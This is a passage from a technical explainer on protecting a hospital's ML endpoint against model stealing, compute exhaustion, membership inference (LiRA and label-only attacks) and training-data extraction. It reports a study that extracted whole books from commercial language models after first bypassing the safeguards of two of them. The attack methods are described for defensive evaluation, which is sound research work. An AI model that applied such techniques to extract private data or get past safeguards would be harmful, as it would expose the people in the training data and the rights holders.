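Another approach is to make callers do some computation for each query, and to make suspicious callers do more. Dziedzic and colleagues built such a system on HashCash, a puzzle scheme originally designed to stop servers being flooded. The server sends a string of characters, and the caller must find a suffix such that the hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of the combined string starts with k zero bits. The best known method is to try suffixes one after another, which takes 2^k attempts on average. The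 server can check the solution with one hash.

The server sets the difficulty separately for each caller:

1. It estimates how much information the query would reveal. For this it uses the privacy cost from PATE, which is high when the teachers disagree.
2. It adds the cost to the caller's running total.
3. It compares the total with what an ordinary user would have accumulated after the same number of queries.
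4. It sets a puzzle whose expected solving time grows exponentially with the difference.
5. It returns the answer once the caller has solved the puzzle.

The system uses PATE only for measurement. It adds no noise to its answers, so it gives the people in the training data no privacy guarantee. The operator must also maintain the teacher models, 50 for the photograph classifier and 250 for two simpler tasks.

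The researchers simulated an ordinary user and several attackers who trained copies of the model on its answers. The table gives the results for the photograph classifier, which was 95.6% accurate.

| Caller | Queries | Accuracy of a model trained on the answers | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 65.7% | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Attacker with photographs of the same kind | 8,000 | 91.7% | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
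| Attacker with photographs of other things | 30,000 | 87.8% | 8 minutes | 24 hours |
| Attacker with artificial images | 20 million | 87.2% | 3.7 days | 34 days |

The puzzles delayed attackers who lacked suitable data, but they added only half a minute to the attack that produced the best copy of the model, which used queries that looked like an ordinary user's. A rival hospital with its own patients' records could send similar queries. Attackers who knew about the defence and chose queries that required little puzzle work did no better than an ordinary user, but an ordinary user's queries can already be enough to copy the model.

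The scheme also has to know which user sent each query. Dziedzic and colleagues argue that fake accounts don't defeat it, since every account still has to solve puzzles. But the penalty grows exponentially with an account's running total. With the value they chose, the solving time doubles for every 93 units of excess in that total. An account with an excess of 930 would therefore face solving times about 1,000 times longer, while ten accounts with an excess of 93 each would face times only twice as long. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest basing the penalty on each query alone, which would remove the advantage of splitting queries among accounts, but they leave testing this to future work.

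### Exhausting the server's compute

A cap directly limits the harm from an attacker who only wants to use up computing power. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys latency attacks, which rely more on requests that each use an unusual amount of computing power than on large numbers of requests. One set of prompts led reasoning models to write about 18,800 tokens on average, six to seven times as many as ordinary prompts did. Another attack, on models that call outside tools, multiplied the cost of a request by up to 658.

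The operator could try to detect such prompts, but detectors make mistakes that attackers can learn to exploit. In the study of reasoning models, the prompts got past three kinds of detector between 98.4% and 99.8% of the time. A limit on output tokens doesn't need to recognise an attack. In the words of the survey, "A cap that performs no classification has no bypass rate." The limit hampers honest users with long or difficult requests, and the operator determines how much by choosing the threshold.

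The server has to enforce a hard cap. Asking a model to reason concisely shortened its answers by about 48% in one study, but the model may ignore the request and a malicious caller can remove it. The cap also has to limit the step that takes the most computation. An object detector, for instance, compares thousands of candidate boxes and then reports the best ones, so limiting the report to ten boxes may not reduce the number of comparisons. With a language model, limiting the output mostly does limit the computation, because every output token takes one more step. But an output limit doesn't reduce the work of reading a long prompt, so the operator needs an input limit too.

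An attacker can stay under each separate limit and still overload the system, for example with one prompt that sets off a chain of calls to other models and tools. The survey recommends accounting for the total load across all stages. Attacking accounts can also each stay within their limits while their combined traffic uses up the server's capacity.

The victim may also be a customer of the provider. Suppose the hospital runs a public chatbot on a commercial API and pays for every token. An attacker who keeps the chatbot busy runs up the hospital's bill, an attack known as "denial of wallet". A spending cap limits the loss but may let the attacker take the chatbot offline. If the cap is $500 a month and the attacker uses it up on the 3rd, the chatbot may be unavailable until the next month. The hospital should therefore also limit each visitor's usage, so that one person cannot spend the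 whole budget.

Customers have still asked for caps. The news site PPC Land reported in 2026 that Google had added spending caps to the Gemini API after developers received unexpected bills.

### What OWASP and MITRE recommend

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software vulnerabilities, treats all of this as one problem. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers floods of requests, denial of wallet and the copying of models through an API. Its recommendations include:

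- rate limits and user quotas;
- limits on the size of inputs;
- timeouts for operations that take too long;
- less detail about token probabilities in the answers;
- monitoring for unusual patterns of use;
- a design that keeps part of the service working under heavy load.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. One defence, as worded in a copy kept by the Luxembourg security centre CIRCL, is "Limit the total number and rate of queries a user can perform." This combines a quota with a rate limit. PromptRiskDB, a third-party database built on ATLAS, lists several attacks that the measure should hinder, including copying a model, searching for inputs that fool it, and inflating a victim's bill.

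Limiting the number of queries does little against a few that each take a lot of compute. For denial-of-service attacks, MITRE's ATLAS catalogue adds input checks and timeouts. Its entry *Excessive Queries* describes attackers who instead send large numbers of ordinary requests to exploit automatic scaling and usage-based billing.

Both organisations define the limit for a "user" or a "single source" but do not specify what counts as one. An operator who follows the advice exactly could still face the 250 accounts in the simulation, each within its limit.

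### The cost to honest users

Providers have often tightened limits because paying customers used more than expected. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for subscribers to Claude Pro and Max, its fixed-price monthly plans. According to the announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. One user on a $200 plan had used "tens of thousands" of dollars' worth of the model, and some others ran its programming tool, Claude Code, continuously in the background.

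The second reason Anthropic gave VentureBeat was that some subscribers broke its rules by sharing accounts or reselling access. A reseller and an enthusiast who runs a program all night can look much the same from the server's side. The weekly limits applied to both, although Anthropic called the enthusiasts' uses "remarkable" and said it wanted to support them.

GitHub went further in April 2026, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to the individual plans for Copilot, its programming assistant, and tightened the limits for existing ones. GitHub said that long sessions with AI agents working in parallel regularly used far more computing power than it had designed the plans for. It began gradually reopening sign-ups in June (*Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening*, 2026) and now prompts users who approach their limit to buy a larger plan.

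Limits inconvenience honest users even when nobody is attacking. In the simulation by Gu, Singh-Smith and their co-authors, the full defence refused about 1.2% of honest requests to the cloud in normal traffic. Software that calls an API has to wait and retry refused requests. OpenAI advises making each wait longer than the last and adding a random element, so that many programs don't all retry at the same moment, and warns that failed requests also count towards the limit.

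A refused request is a nuisance in a photo app, but if the hospital's classifier refuses a clinician during a flu outbreak, it may delay a diagnosis. The hospital could set the limits for verified clinicians well above their busiest day and reserve capacity for them, while keeping much tighter limits for everyone else. Clinicians' accounts would then be the most valuable ones for an attacker to steal.

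## Does it stop membership inference?

An attacker who wants to know whether Anna was in the training data of a hospital's classifier can send the same request as a clinician submitting her measurements. The attacker learns more from the answer because they have trained shadow models beforehand, and no rate limit can prevent that training. Differential privacy does limit what the attacker can conclude, but how tightly depends on ε.

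### Guessing from the loss

A classifier's loss on a record is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. The simplest attack compares every record's loss with the same threshold and guesses that records below it were in the training data.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested an attack that treats a low loss as a sign that an example was in the training data. They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, using 25,000 photographs for training and holding out another 25,000 as non-members. The attack guessed right about 60% of the time, against 50% for random guessing. But its most confident guesses of membership were no better than chance. Of the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, only 48% had been in the training data, because an easy picture has a low loss whether or not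 the network trained on it. The attack was reliable only for the 1% of photographs with the highest loss, all of which were non-members.

An attack's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) describe it better than its accuracy does. The TPR is the share of members the attacker flags as members, and the FPR is the share of non-members the attacker flags as members. Suppose 100,000 people live near the hospital and 1,000 of them were in its HIV data. An attacker with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40% would flag 600 members and 39,600 non-members, so 1.5% of the people flagged would be members. An attacker with a TPR of 8.4% and an FPR of 0.1% would flag 84 members and 99 non-members, so 46% would be members.

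Average accuracy also does not show who is at risk. Carlini and his co-authors compare two hypothetical attacks. One always identifies a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Their average accuracy is the same, but the second is useless in practice. The paper therefore recommends reporting the true positive rate at a fixed low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. At that false positive rate, the loss-threshold attack identified none of the members.

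### LiRA

The same paper introduced the likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, which estimates separately for each record how much training on it changes a model's answer. Against the hospital it would go like this:

1. Collect records similar to the hospital's and draw many random training sets from them. Put Anna's record into half of the sets.
2. Train a shadow model on each set.
3. Get each shadow model's probability p for Anna's correct diagnosis and convert it to φ = ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale the values roughly follow a bell curve.
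4. Fit one bell curve to the models trained with Anna and another to the models trained without her.
5. Query the hospital's endpoint with her record and convert its answer in the same way.
6. Divide the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second. If the ratio is large enough, guess that she was in the data.

Suppose the shadow models average φ = 4.5 when trained on Anna's record and 1.0 when trained without it, both with a standard deviation of 1. The endpoint gives her diagnosis a probability of 0.99, so φ is 4.6, which is about 640 times as likely if her record was in the training data. Ben's illness is obvious from his measurements, so the shadow models average 4.7 with his record and 4.5 without it. The endpoint gives his diagnosis 0.99 too, but his ratio is about 1, so the attacker learns almost nothing. A loss threshold would treat the two patients alike because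 their diagnoses get the same probability.

Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on photographs in 10 and in 100 classes, using 256 shadow models.

| Attack | Accuracy, 10 classes | TPR at 0.1% FPR, 10 classes | TPR at 0.1% FPR, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all records | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| First attack with shadow models (2016) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
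| Separate loss threshold for each record (2019) | 56.3% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

The attacks hardly differ in accuracy, but LiRA identifies about five times as many of the ten-class photographs as the best older attack in the table. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) reports the same pattern. It found that the loss threshold did better than chance on average but close to chance at low FPR, and that LiRA was the strongest of four attacks.

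The attack mainly requires computing time. Each shadow model for the photographs took about six minutes to train, so training 256 of them takes a little over a day on one machine, and the attacker can reuse them for every photograph in the set. The attack weakens quickly with fewer than 64 models. An "offline" version takes less computing because the attacker trains only models without the target records, before choosing which records to test. Its TPR was 7.1%, compared with 8.4% for the full attack.

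The attacker's data need not overlap with the hospital's, but the attack is weaker if the two come from different populations. A rival hospital would therefore be well placed to attack. Guessing the wrong type of network did little to weaken the attack, as long as the guess was similar to the real type. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still describes LiRA as the main benchmark for new attacks.

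### When the endpoint hides its scores

LiRA uses the model's confidence, so an operator might round the scores or return only the label. Rounding removes some of the information LiRA uses. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 are 4.6 and 9.2 on LiRA's scale, but both round to 1.0. Either defence still reveals the predicted label, which is all a label-only attack needs.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, ran a label-only attack against HAMP, a defence that trains a model to be less confident and then replaces its scores with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. They made 18 versions of each photograph by flipping it and shifting it by a few pixels, and recorded whether the model labelled each version correctly. A model is more likely to label altered versions of a photograph correctly if it trained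 on that photograph, so they used a simple classifier, fitted on shadow models, to guess membership from the 18 results.

Standard LiRA, using HAMP's random scores, had a true positive rate of 2.1% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The label-only attack's true positive rate was almost three times as high, and it reached 28.5% on deliberately mislabelled photographs. A label can reveal a lot in such cases. If Anna's record entered the training data with the wrong diagnosis, a model that returns the same wrong diagnosis for her measurements has probably memorised the record.

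Hiding the scores helped somewhat. On the mislabelled photographs, LiRA with the original scores was more than twice as successful as the label-only attack. Aerni and colleagues suspect that label-only attacks with more queries could close this gap. Hiding the scores would also keep them from the hospital's clinicians.

### What a given ε promises

The definition of differential privacy gives a limit on any membership attack in a few steps. Let D be the hospital's data with Anna, and D′ the same data without her. Let S be the set of trained models that would lead the attacker, after all their queries, to conclude that she was in the data. If she was, the probability that training produces a model in S is the attack's TPR. If she wasn't, it is the FPR. Put into the definition, these give

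TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, the number of queries makes no difference. The inequality also holds with the two datasets swapped and for the models outside S, which gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ. The table uses whichever limit is stricter, with an FPR of 0.1% and a negligible δ. The last column assumes that 1% of the people tested were in the data.

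| ε | Highest possible TPR | Highest share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 6 | 40% | 80% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 91% |

At ε = 2 the attacker can identify at most 0.74% of members, and most of the accusations would be false. At ε = 8 the first inequality gives an upper bound of 298% on the TPR, which has no effect, and the second gives 99.97%. At this FPR, the guarantee provides almost no protection once ε reaches about 7.

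If the privacy unit is one visit and ε = 1, Anna's five visits raise the highest possible TPR for her from 0.27% to 14.8%.

The rates in the inequality also refer to one fixed record. They describe how often the attacker would be right about Anna if the hospital trained its model many times, with and without her record. Most published attack results instead give the share of a whole dataset that the attacker identifies from one model, which can be low even if Anna is fully exposed.

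### What attacks find when ε is large

Private training with a large ε often resists known attacks far better than the inequality requires. Carlini and colleagues trained small networks on the ten-class photographs with DP-SGD and attacked them with LiRA. They measured the attack's success by AUC, which is AUROC on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is guessing. With loose clipping and no noise, the networks classified 84.0% of photographs correctly and the AUC was 0.67. With a noise multiplier of 0.2 and tighter clipping, accuracy was 77.1% and the AUC fell to 0.53. The ε of that model was above 5,000, which is too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

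Jayaraman and Evans were more pessimistic in 2019. They found that, on complex tasks, settings that reduced accuracy only slightly gave little effective privacy, while settings with strong privacy gave useless models, according to *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020). Demelius and colleagues report that Jayaraman and Evans ran membership inference and another attack on models whose ε they had calculated with different relaxed versions of differential privacy. These versions need less noise for the same stated ε, and the attacks succeeded more often against the models with less noise. The improvement in accuracy that Google's software developers call "free" therefore keeps the same stated guarantee but weakens protection against these attacks.

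Later experiments also find that models trained with less noise leak more, but they differ on how much noise gives a useful balance between privacy and accuracy. Aerni and colleagues used DP-SGD to train networks to 88% accuracy on the ten-class photographs, with an ε above 3,000, and even an attack aimed at the most exposed records had a TPR of only 2.7%. Part of the difference is probably due to their newer training methods, which raise accuracy for the same amount of noise.

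### Defences without a guarantee

Differentially private training with a large ε should be compared with defences that have no formal guarantee but are claimed to stop real attacks with less loss of accuracy. Aerni and colleagues re-tested five of these defences and found that the original evaluations had missed most of the leakage.

The evaluations averaged over whole datasets, which can be misleading. As an example, the researchers describe a "defence" that publishes whether one particular person was in the data and reveals nothing about anyone else. This defence scores better as the dataset grows, though it never protects that person. Real models also expose some people more than others. The researchers used 20,000 networks, each trained on a random half of the photographs, to calculate a TPR for each photograph. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack identified about 4% of members on average,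 but the TPR for the most exposed photograph was 99.9%. The most exposed photographs had wrong labels, such as people labelled "truck", or showed something unusual, such as a boat on land. In hospital data, the equivalents would be misdiagnosed patients and those with rare conditions.

The evaluations also used weak attacks, or strong ones that did not suit the defence, such as LiRA against HAMP. They compared the defences with poor versions of DP-SGD, none of which was more than 80% accurate on these photographs.

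Training 20,000 networks for every defence would be impractical, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 canaries that imitate the most exposed records. They trained 64 networks per defence, each with a random half of the canaries, and attacked only the canaries. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% for four of the defences, an ordinary network, and DP-SGD.

| Training method | Standard attack, ordinary photographs | Adapted attack, canaries | Model's accuracy |
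|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP: low confidence, random scores | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss: keeps the training loss from falling too low | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA: a student learns from teachers that never saw the record | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| DFKD: a student learns from synthetic pictures | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| DP-SGD, ε above 3,000 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, ε above 100 million | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
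| DP-SGD, tuned for still higher accuracy | 4.8% | 63.2% | 91.8% |
| No defence | 13.4% | 100% | 94.1% |

DFKD's student never saw a real picture. The defence looked the safest of the four on ordinary photographs but was nearly the worst on canaries. SELENA failed on mislabelled photographs with near-duplicates in the data. A teacher that learned the wrong label from one copy can apply it to the other and pass it on to the student. Patients who return for similar visits would create many near-duplicates in a hospital's data. Attacks on the fifth defence, a form of self-supervised learning, reached a TPR of 65%, but only with direct access to an inner part of the model, which callers of an endpoint don't have.

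Standard techniques against overfitting also weaken LiRA. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) used such techniques, including varying the images during training. This cut the attack's TPR at 0.1% FPR from 10.3% to 2.7% and raised model accuracy from 93.6% to 94.1%. Starting from a network pretrained on other images lowered the TPR to 0.5% and raised accuracy to 97.0%.

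They also had the attacker choose the threshold using only shadow models, because a real attacker does not know which of the hospital's records are members. Against the network with standard techniques, an attacker who aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001% got 0.033% on average. If 1% of the people tested were members, about two thirds of the accusations would be right, though the result varied widely between networks.

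This is good news for most patients, and a hospital should train this way in any case. But these rates are averages over all records, the kind of measure that made DFKD look safe, so they are weak evidence of the risk to the few patients whose records stand out.

### Why the bound and the attacks disagree

An auditor can turn the inequality around to get a lower limit on ε from a successful attack:

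ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

For the DP-SGD network with a TPR of 2.7% at an FPR of 0.1%, this gives a lower bound on ε of ln 27, or about 3.3. The formal accounting gives an ε of more than 3,000, and the true value could lie anywhere between the two. For the network with an accounted ε above 100 million, the attack gives a lower bound of 4.6. These lower bounds are rough because they don't allow for sampling error, as a proper audit would.

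An audit needs many trials to measure a low FPR. The 64 networks and 500 canaries gave 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% meant 16 false accusations. An auditor who uses a single canary must train thousands of networks to get the same precision. Aerni and colleagues note that a 2023 method by Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski needs only one training run but gives a looser estimate. At an FPR of 0.1%, even a perfect attack proves only ε ≥ 6.9 with this formula.

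The gap might mean that the guarantee is too pessimistic for an endpoint. Aerni and colleagues point out that the accounting for DP-SGD is tight in the worst case, but a caller sees only the finished model's answers. A proof for more natural conditions might give a much smaller ε for the same training run.

It might also mean that the attacks are still too weak. LiRA was about ten times as powerful as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates, and defences that had passed their original tests failed when researchers adapted the attack and tested the most vulnerable records. Aerni and colleagues know of no attack on a finished DP-SGD model that beats LiRA, but when ε is in the thousands, the theoretical guarantee is too weak to rule one out.

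According to Demelius and colleagues, operators often chose a large ε because attacks fell far short of the bound. The experiments support this choice as a practical defence, since DP-SGD did better than every heuristic of similar accuracy until the researchers pushed it to its limit. But the protection can disappear suddenly. Between the last two DP-SGD settings in the table, accuracy rose by 0.7 points and the TPR on canaries jumped from 9.5% to 63.2%. An attacker can also save Anna's score today and analyse it with a better method in five years, without sending another query, and only a small ε protects her against that.

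### Language models

LiRA is hard to run against a large language model because training each shadow model takes as much compute as training the target. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran it at a moderate scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text and used 128 of them for each attack.

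Under normal conditions, with one pass through the data and about 20 training tokens per parameter, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 and did not rise steadily with model size. For one model, 713 of the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked highest had been in the training data, compared with half of all the texts tested. If only 1 in 100 of the texts tested had been in the training data, about 2% of membership claims based on equally strong evidence would be correct.

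The attack worked much better when a model trained on the same data more than once. One model's AUC rose from 0.57 after the first pass through its data to 0.80 after the tenth. Another model had an AUC of 0.62 after one pass through its whole dataset and 0.74 after two passes through half of it. A hospital that fine-tunes a language model for several passes on a small set of patients' notes therefore faces more risk than a company that trains a model on web text once. Longer texts and texts used late in training were also easier to detect.

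Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 on large models with attacks that needed much less compute. Hayes and colleagues explain that these studies used texts from after a model's cut-off date as non-members, so the attacks may have detected newer writing instead of membership. In controlled tests, such attacks often barely beat guessing. However, Liu and colleagues stress that a model with a weak membership signal can still reproduce its training text.

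A caller who sees no token probabilities cannot compute the loss on a text, because the loss depends on the probability of each token. If the API gives probabilities for only the 20 most likely next tokens, the caller may need one request for every token of the text, and will still miss the probability of any token outside the top 20. For a text of 1,000 tokens, those requests take about 17 minutes even at only 60 requests a minute. The missing probabilities and the cost of training shadow models are much greater obstacles than the rate limit.

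### What query limits change

The table shows how many queries each attack sends per record and how many records one account could test under a lifetime quota of 10,000 queries. The first two rows and the LiRA rows come from Carlini and colleagues' experiments on photographs in ten classes, and the last row comes from the attack on HAMP.

| Attack | Queries per record | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Records tested per account |
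|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 1 | 0.0% | 10,000 |
| Loss on 100 noisy copies of the record | 100 | 0.0% | 100 |
| LiRA, the record alone | 1 | 5.6% | 10,000 |
| LiRA, with its mirror image | 2 | 7.5% | 5,000 |
| LiRA, 18 flipped and shifted versions | 18 | 8.4% | 555 |
| LiRA, all 162 versions | 162 | 8.4% | 61 |
| Label-only, 18 versions | 18 | About 6% | 555 |

An attacker interested only in Anna needs between 1 and 18 queries. The hospital's limit of 60 requests a minute, with a burst of 60, would let all of them through at once. More queries would not help, since LiRA did no better with 162 versions of a photograph than with 18.

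The hospital could refuse repeated queries about nearly identical records. The attacker would still have one query per person, which gave two thirds of LiRA's full TPR on the photographs. Patients' measurements are more like tabular data than images, so an attacker can't send mirrored copies of them as extra queries. In Jebreel and Sánchez's experiments on purchase records, LiRA sent only one query per record, so this limit would not have affected it. Its TPR was 4.5% at an FPR of 0.1%, or 0.8% when the model was trained to reduce overfitting. A cap below one query per patient would make the classifier useless to clinicians.

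Quotas do slow an attacker who wants to screen a whole town. With a quota of 10,000 queries per account, testing all 100,000 people near the hospital would take ten accounts at one query per person, or 180 accounts at 18 queries per person.

Query limits can also hinder attackers who replace shadow models with queries. The University of Washington's *Preserving the privacy of AI training data*, a repost of an Amazon article, describes a 2023 attack in which the attacker sends a sample of similar records to the endpoint and trains one small model on the returned scores. That model predicts how confident the endpoint should be about a record it has never seen, so the attacker then needs only one query per target. Against an image classifier, 97% of the records the attacker flagged were members, though that share would fall if few of the records tested were members. At 60 queries a minute, one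 account would take about 14 hours to collect scores for a sample of 50,000 records. The quota of 10,000 queries would stop that account a fifth of the way through, but an attacker with five accounts could finish.

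## Does it stop the extraction of training data?

Training-data extraction gives an attacker the text itself, such as a phone number or a chapter of a novel, whereas membership inference only confirms that a record they already hold was in the training data. A query cap can hinder extraction only if the model rarely outputs the text. Differential privacy can prevent extraction if the text is hard to guess and appears in few training records.

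### From GPT-2 to whole novels

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to produce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word, some of them rare or sensitive, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, despite its safety training. They could not inspect OpenAI's data, so they counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text the model had probably trained on. The longest passage they extracted had slightly more than 4,000 characters.

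*Extracting books from production language models*, published in January 2026, tested whether attackers could extract whole books. Its authors ran the experiments in August and September 2025 on four commercial models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They tried thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright in the United States, and mostly chose titles that an open model was known to have memorised. Each run had three stages:

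1. Give the model a few words from the opening of the book and check whether its reply roughly matches what follows.
2. If it does, ask the model to continue, again and again, without supplying any more of the book.
3. Compare the output with the real book and count only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order.

As a control, the researchers also tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. None of the models got past the first stage with it.

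The table shows the best runs for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The last two columns cover only the second stage.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Requests to continue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

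Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text when asked. The researchers first had to bypass safeguards in the other two models, which took 258 attempts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 then refused to continue after the first chapter.

Most runs on the copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced at least 94% of four books, two of them in copyright, but no model could continue the romance novel *The Duchess War*. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that came to about 3,700 words. The settings differed between models and most figures come from a single run, so the results don't show which model memorises most. The figures are also minimums, since a more intensive procedure recovered more text from GPT-4.1.

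Rate limits would hardly have slowed these runs. The Claude run took 738 queries, which fits within a cap of 1,000 a day and would take about 12 minutes at 60 requests a minute. The GPT-4.1 run would have taken more than five days under the daily cap, almost entirely because of the safeguards. The volume of text is no obstacle either, because the novel's roughly 105,000 tokens are about one minute's output allowance on Anthropic's lowest standard paid tier in late 2026.

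Differential privacy for each training sequence would not have guaranteed these books much protection. A famous novel probably appears on the web in many copies and many more quotations, and each copy counts as a separate record.

### VaultGemma's memorisation test

VaultGemma, which Google trained with differential privacy from the start, gives the best evidence on ordinary training text. Google drew about a million samples evenly from the sources of the model's training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each sample, and checked whether it produced the next 50. The test counted exact copies and copies that differed by up to 10%.

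*VaultGemma* reports that the test found no copies of either kind, while every non-private Gemma model reproduced some of its training text. Among the non-private models, the rate fell from about 1% for a first-generation model to 0.04% for Gemma 2 2B and 0.0005%, or five in a million, for Gemma 3 1B. The developers attribute the fall to changes in the models' architecture and training recipe. VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 recipe, so those changes can't explain its result. Finding no copies in a million samples is still compatible with a true rate of up to about three in a million.

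Random samples of web text mostly appear once, and models rarely memorise such text even when trained without differential privacy. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, therefore tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. Given the first 50 tokens, VaultGemma completed the next 50 exactly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. With five tries per passage, the rate rose to 9.8% for VaultGemma and 13.6% for Gemma 2 2B.

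Diwan and colleagues could not check whether VaultGemma had trained on these passages, though text that common in the Pile is probably common in Google's data too. One passage that VaultGemma completed was the second half of a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that looks random. A model can't work out such a string from patterns in English, so VaultGemma must have learned it from its training data.

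Both results are consistent with VaultGemma's guarantee of ε = 2 per sequence. By group privacy, a passage that appears in five sequences has a weaker guarantee of ε = 10, which rules out little. The guarantee gives good protection to the text that the developers tested but little to the text that Diwan and colleagues tested.

### A limit on the gain

Liu and colleagues argue that researchers have expected the wrong thing of differential privacy. Suppose an attacker would produce a certain text with probability p₀ by guessing, without help from the training record that contains it. They cite a bound on the attacker's chance of reconstructing the text from a model that did train on the record:

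chance ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ

Apart from δ, training on a record under differential privacy can multiply an attacker's odds by at most e^ε, or about 7.4 at ε = 2. Odds of 1 to 999 can then rise to 7.4 to 999, and even odds can rise to 7.4 to 1.

| Chance without the record | Highest chance with it at ε = 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 7.4 in a billion |
| 0.001 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 88% |

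The guarantee protects a random nine-digit patient number (first row) very well, but an attacker may be right 88% of the time about a diagnosis that half the hospital's patients share (last row).

Differential privacy limits how much a record adds to the chance that the model produces a text, but it doesn't limit the chance itself. Whether this is a weakness depends on the harm. If a model trained without Anna's record would have written the same sentence, including her record did her little harm. A publisher whose novel comes out of the model can still complain, because the output is a copy even if the model would have produced it without the publisher's record.

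Liu and colleagues also prove that a strict privacy guarantee does not imply a low risk of extraction. At ε = 2, their argument applies to texts with p₀ above about 0.30. It compares two upper limits, so it proves that the guarantee permits extraction of such texts, but not that any real model produces them.

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, worked out exactly when the guarantee is enough. In their setting, the attacker may send the model any number of prompts and must then submit a list of at most m guesses. Let κ be the chance that the best such list would contain the secret without the record's help. If δ = 0, the attacker's chance of success is at most the smaller of

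e^ε · κ and 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − κ)

For κ = 0.5 and ε = 2, the limit is 93%, and the paper constructs an algorithm that reaches it. This limit is higher than 88% because it applies to a guarantee that compares training with and without the record. The formula that gives 88% applies to a guarantee that compares two datasets in which one record replaces another.

It follows that whenever a private model gives up a secret with high probability, the secret was easy to guess to begin with. They express this in bits of min-entropy, where a secret with H bits has at most a 1 in 2^H chance of being guessed at the first try. To keep the attacker's chance below a level τ of at most one half, it is enough that

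H ≥ 1.44 · ε + log₂(m/τ)

At ε = 2, a secret needs about 13 bits of entropy to keep the risk of extraction below 1 in 1,000 if the attacker has one guess, and about 23 bits if the attacker has 1,000. A random four-digit PIN has 13.3 bits, so it meets this limit only against a single guess. A random nine-digit number has 29.9 bits, so it meets the limit even against 1,000 guesses. A login page that locks after a few wrong PINs limits the number of guesses, but a query cap on the model's endpoint does not.

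By group privacy, each further copy of the secret in the training data raises the number of bits the secret needs by 1.44 · ε. With ten copies at ε = 2, the secret needs about 39 bits to be protected against one guess, which is more than the nine-digit number has.

### Secrets that repeat in the fine-tuning data

When a hospital fine-tunes a language model on patients' notes, the same phone number may appear in dozens of them. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how many repetitions make such details extractable. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to the fine-tuning data of four small models, with 1 to 50 copies of each address or number. Their attacker knew the text just before the secret, asked the model to continue that text, and succeeded if the secret appeared anywhere in the answer.

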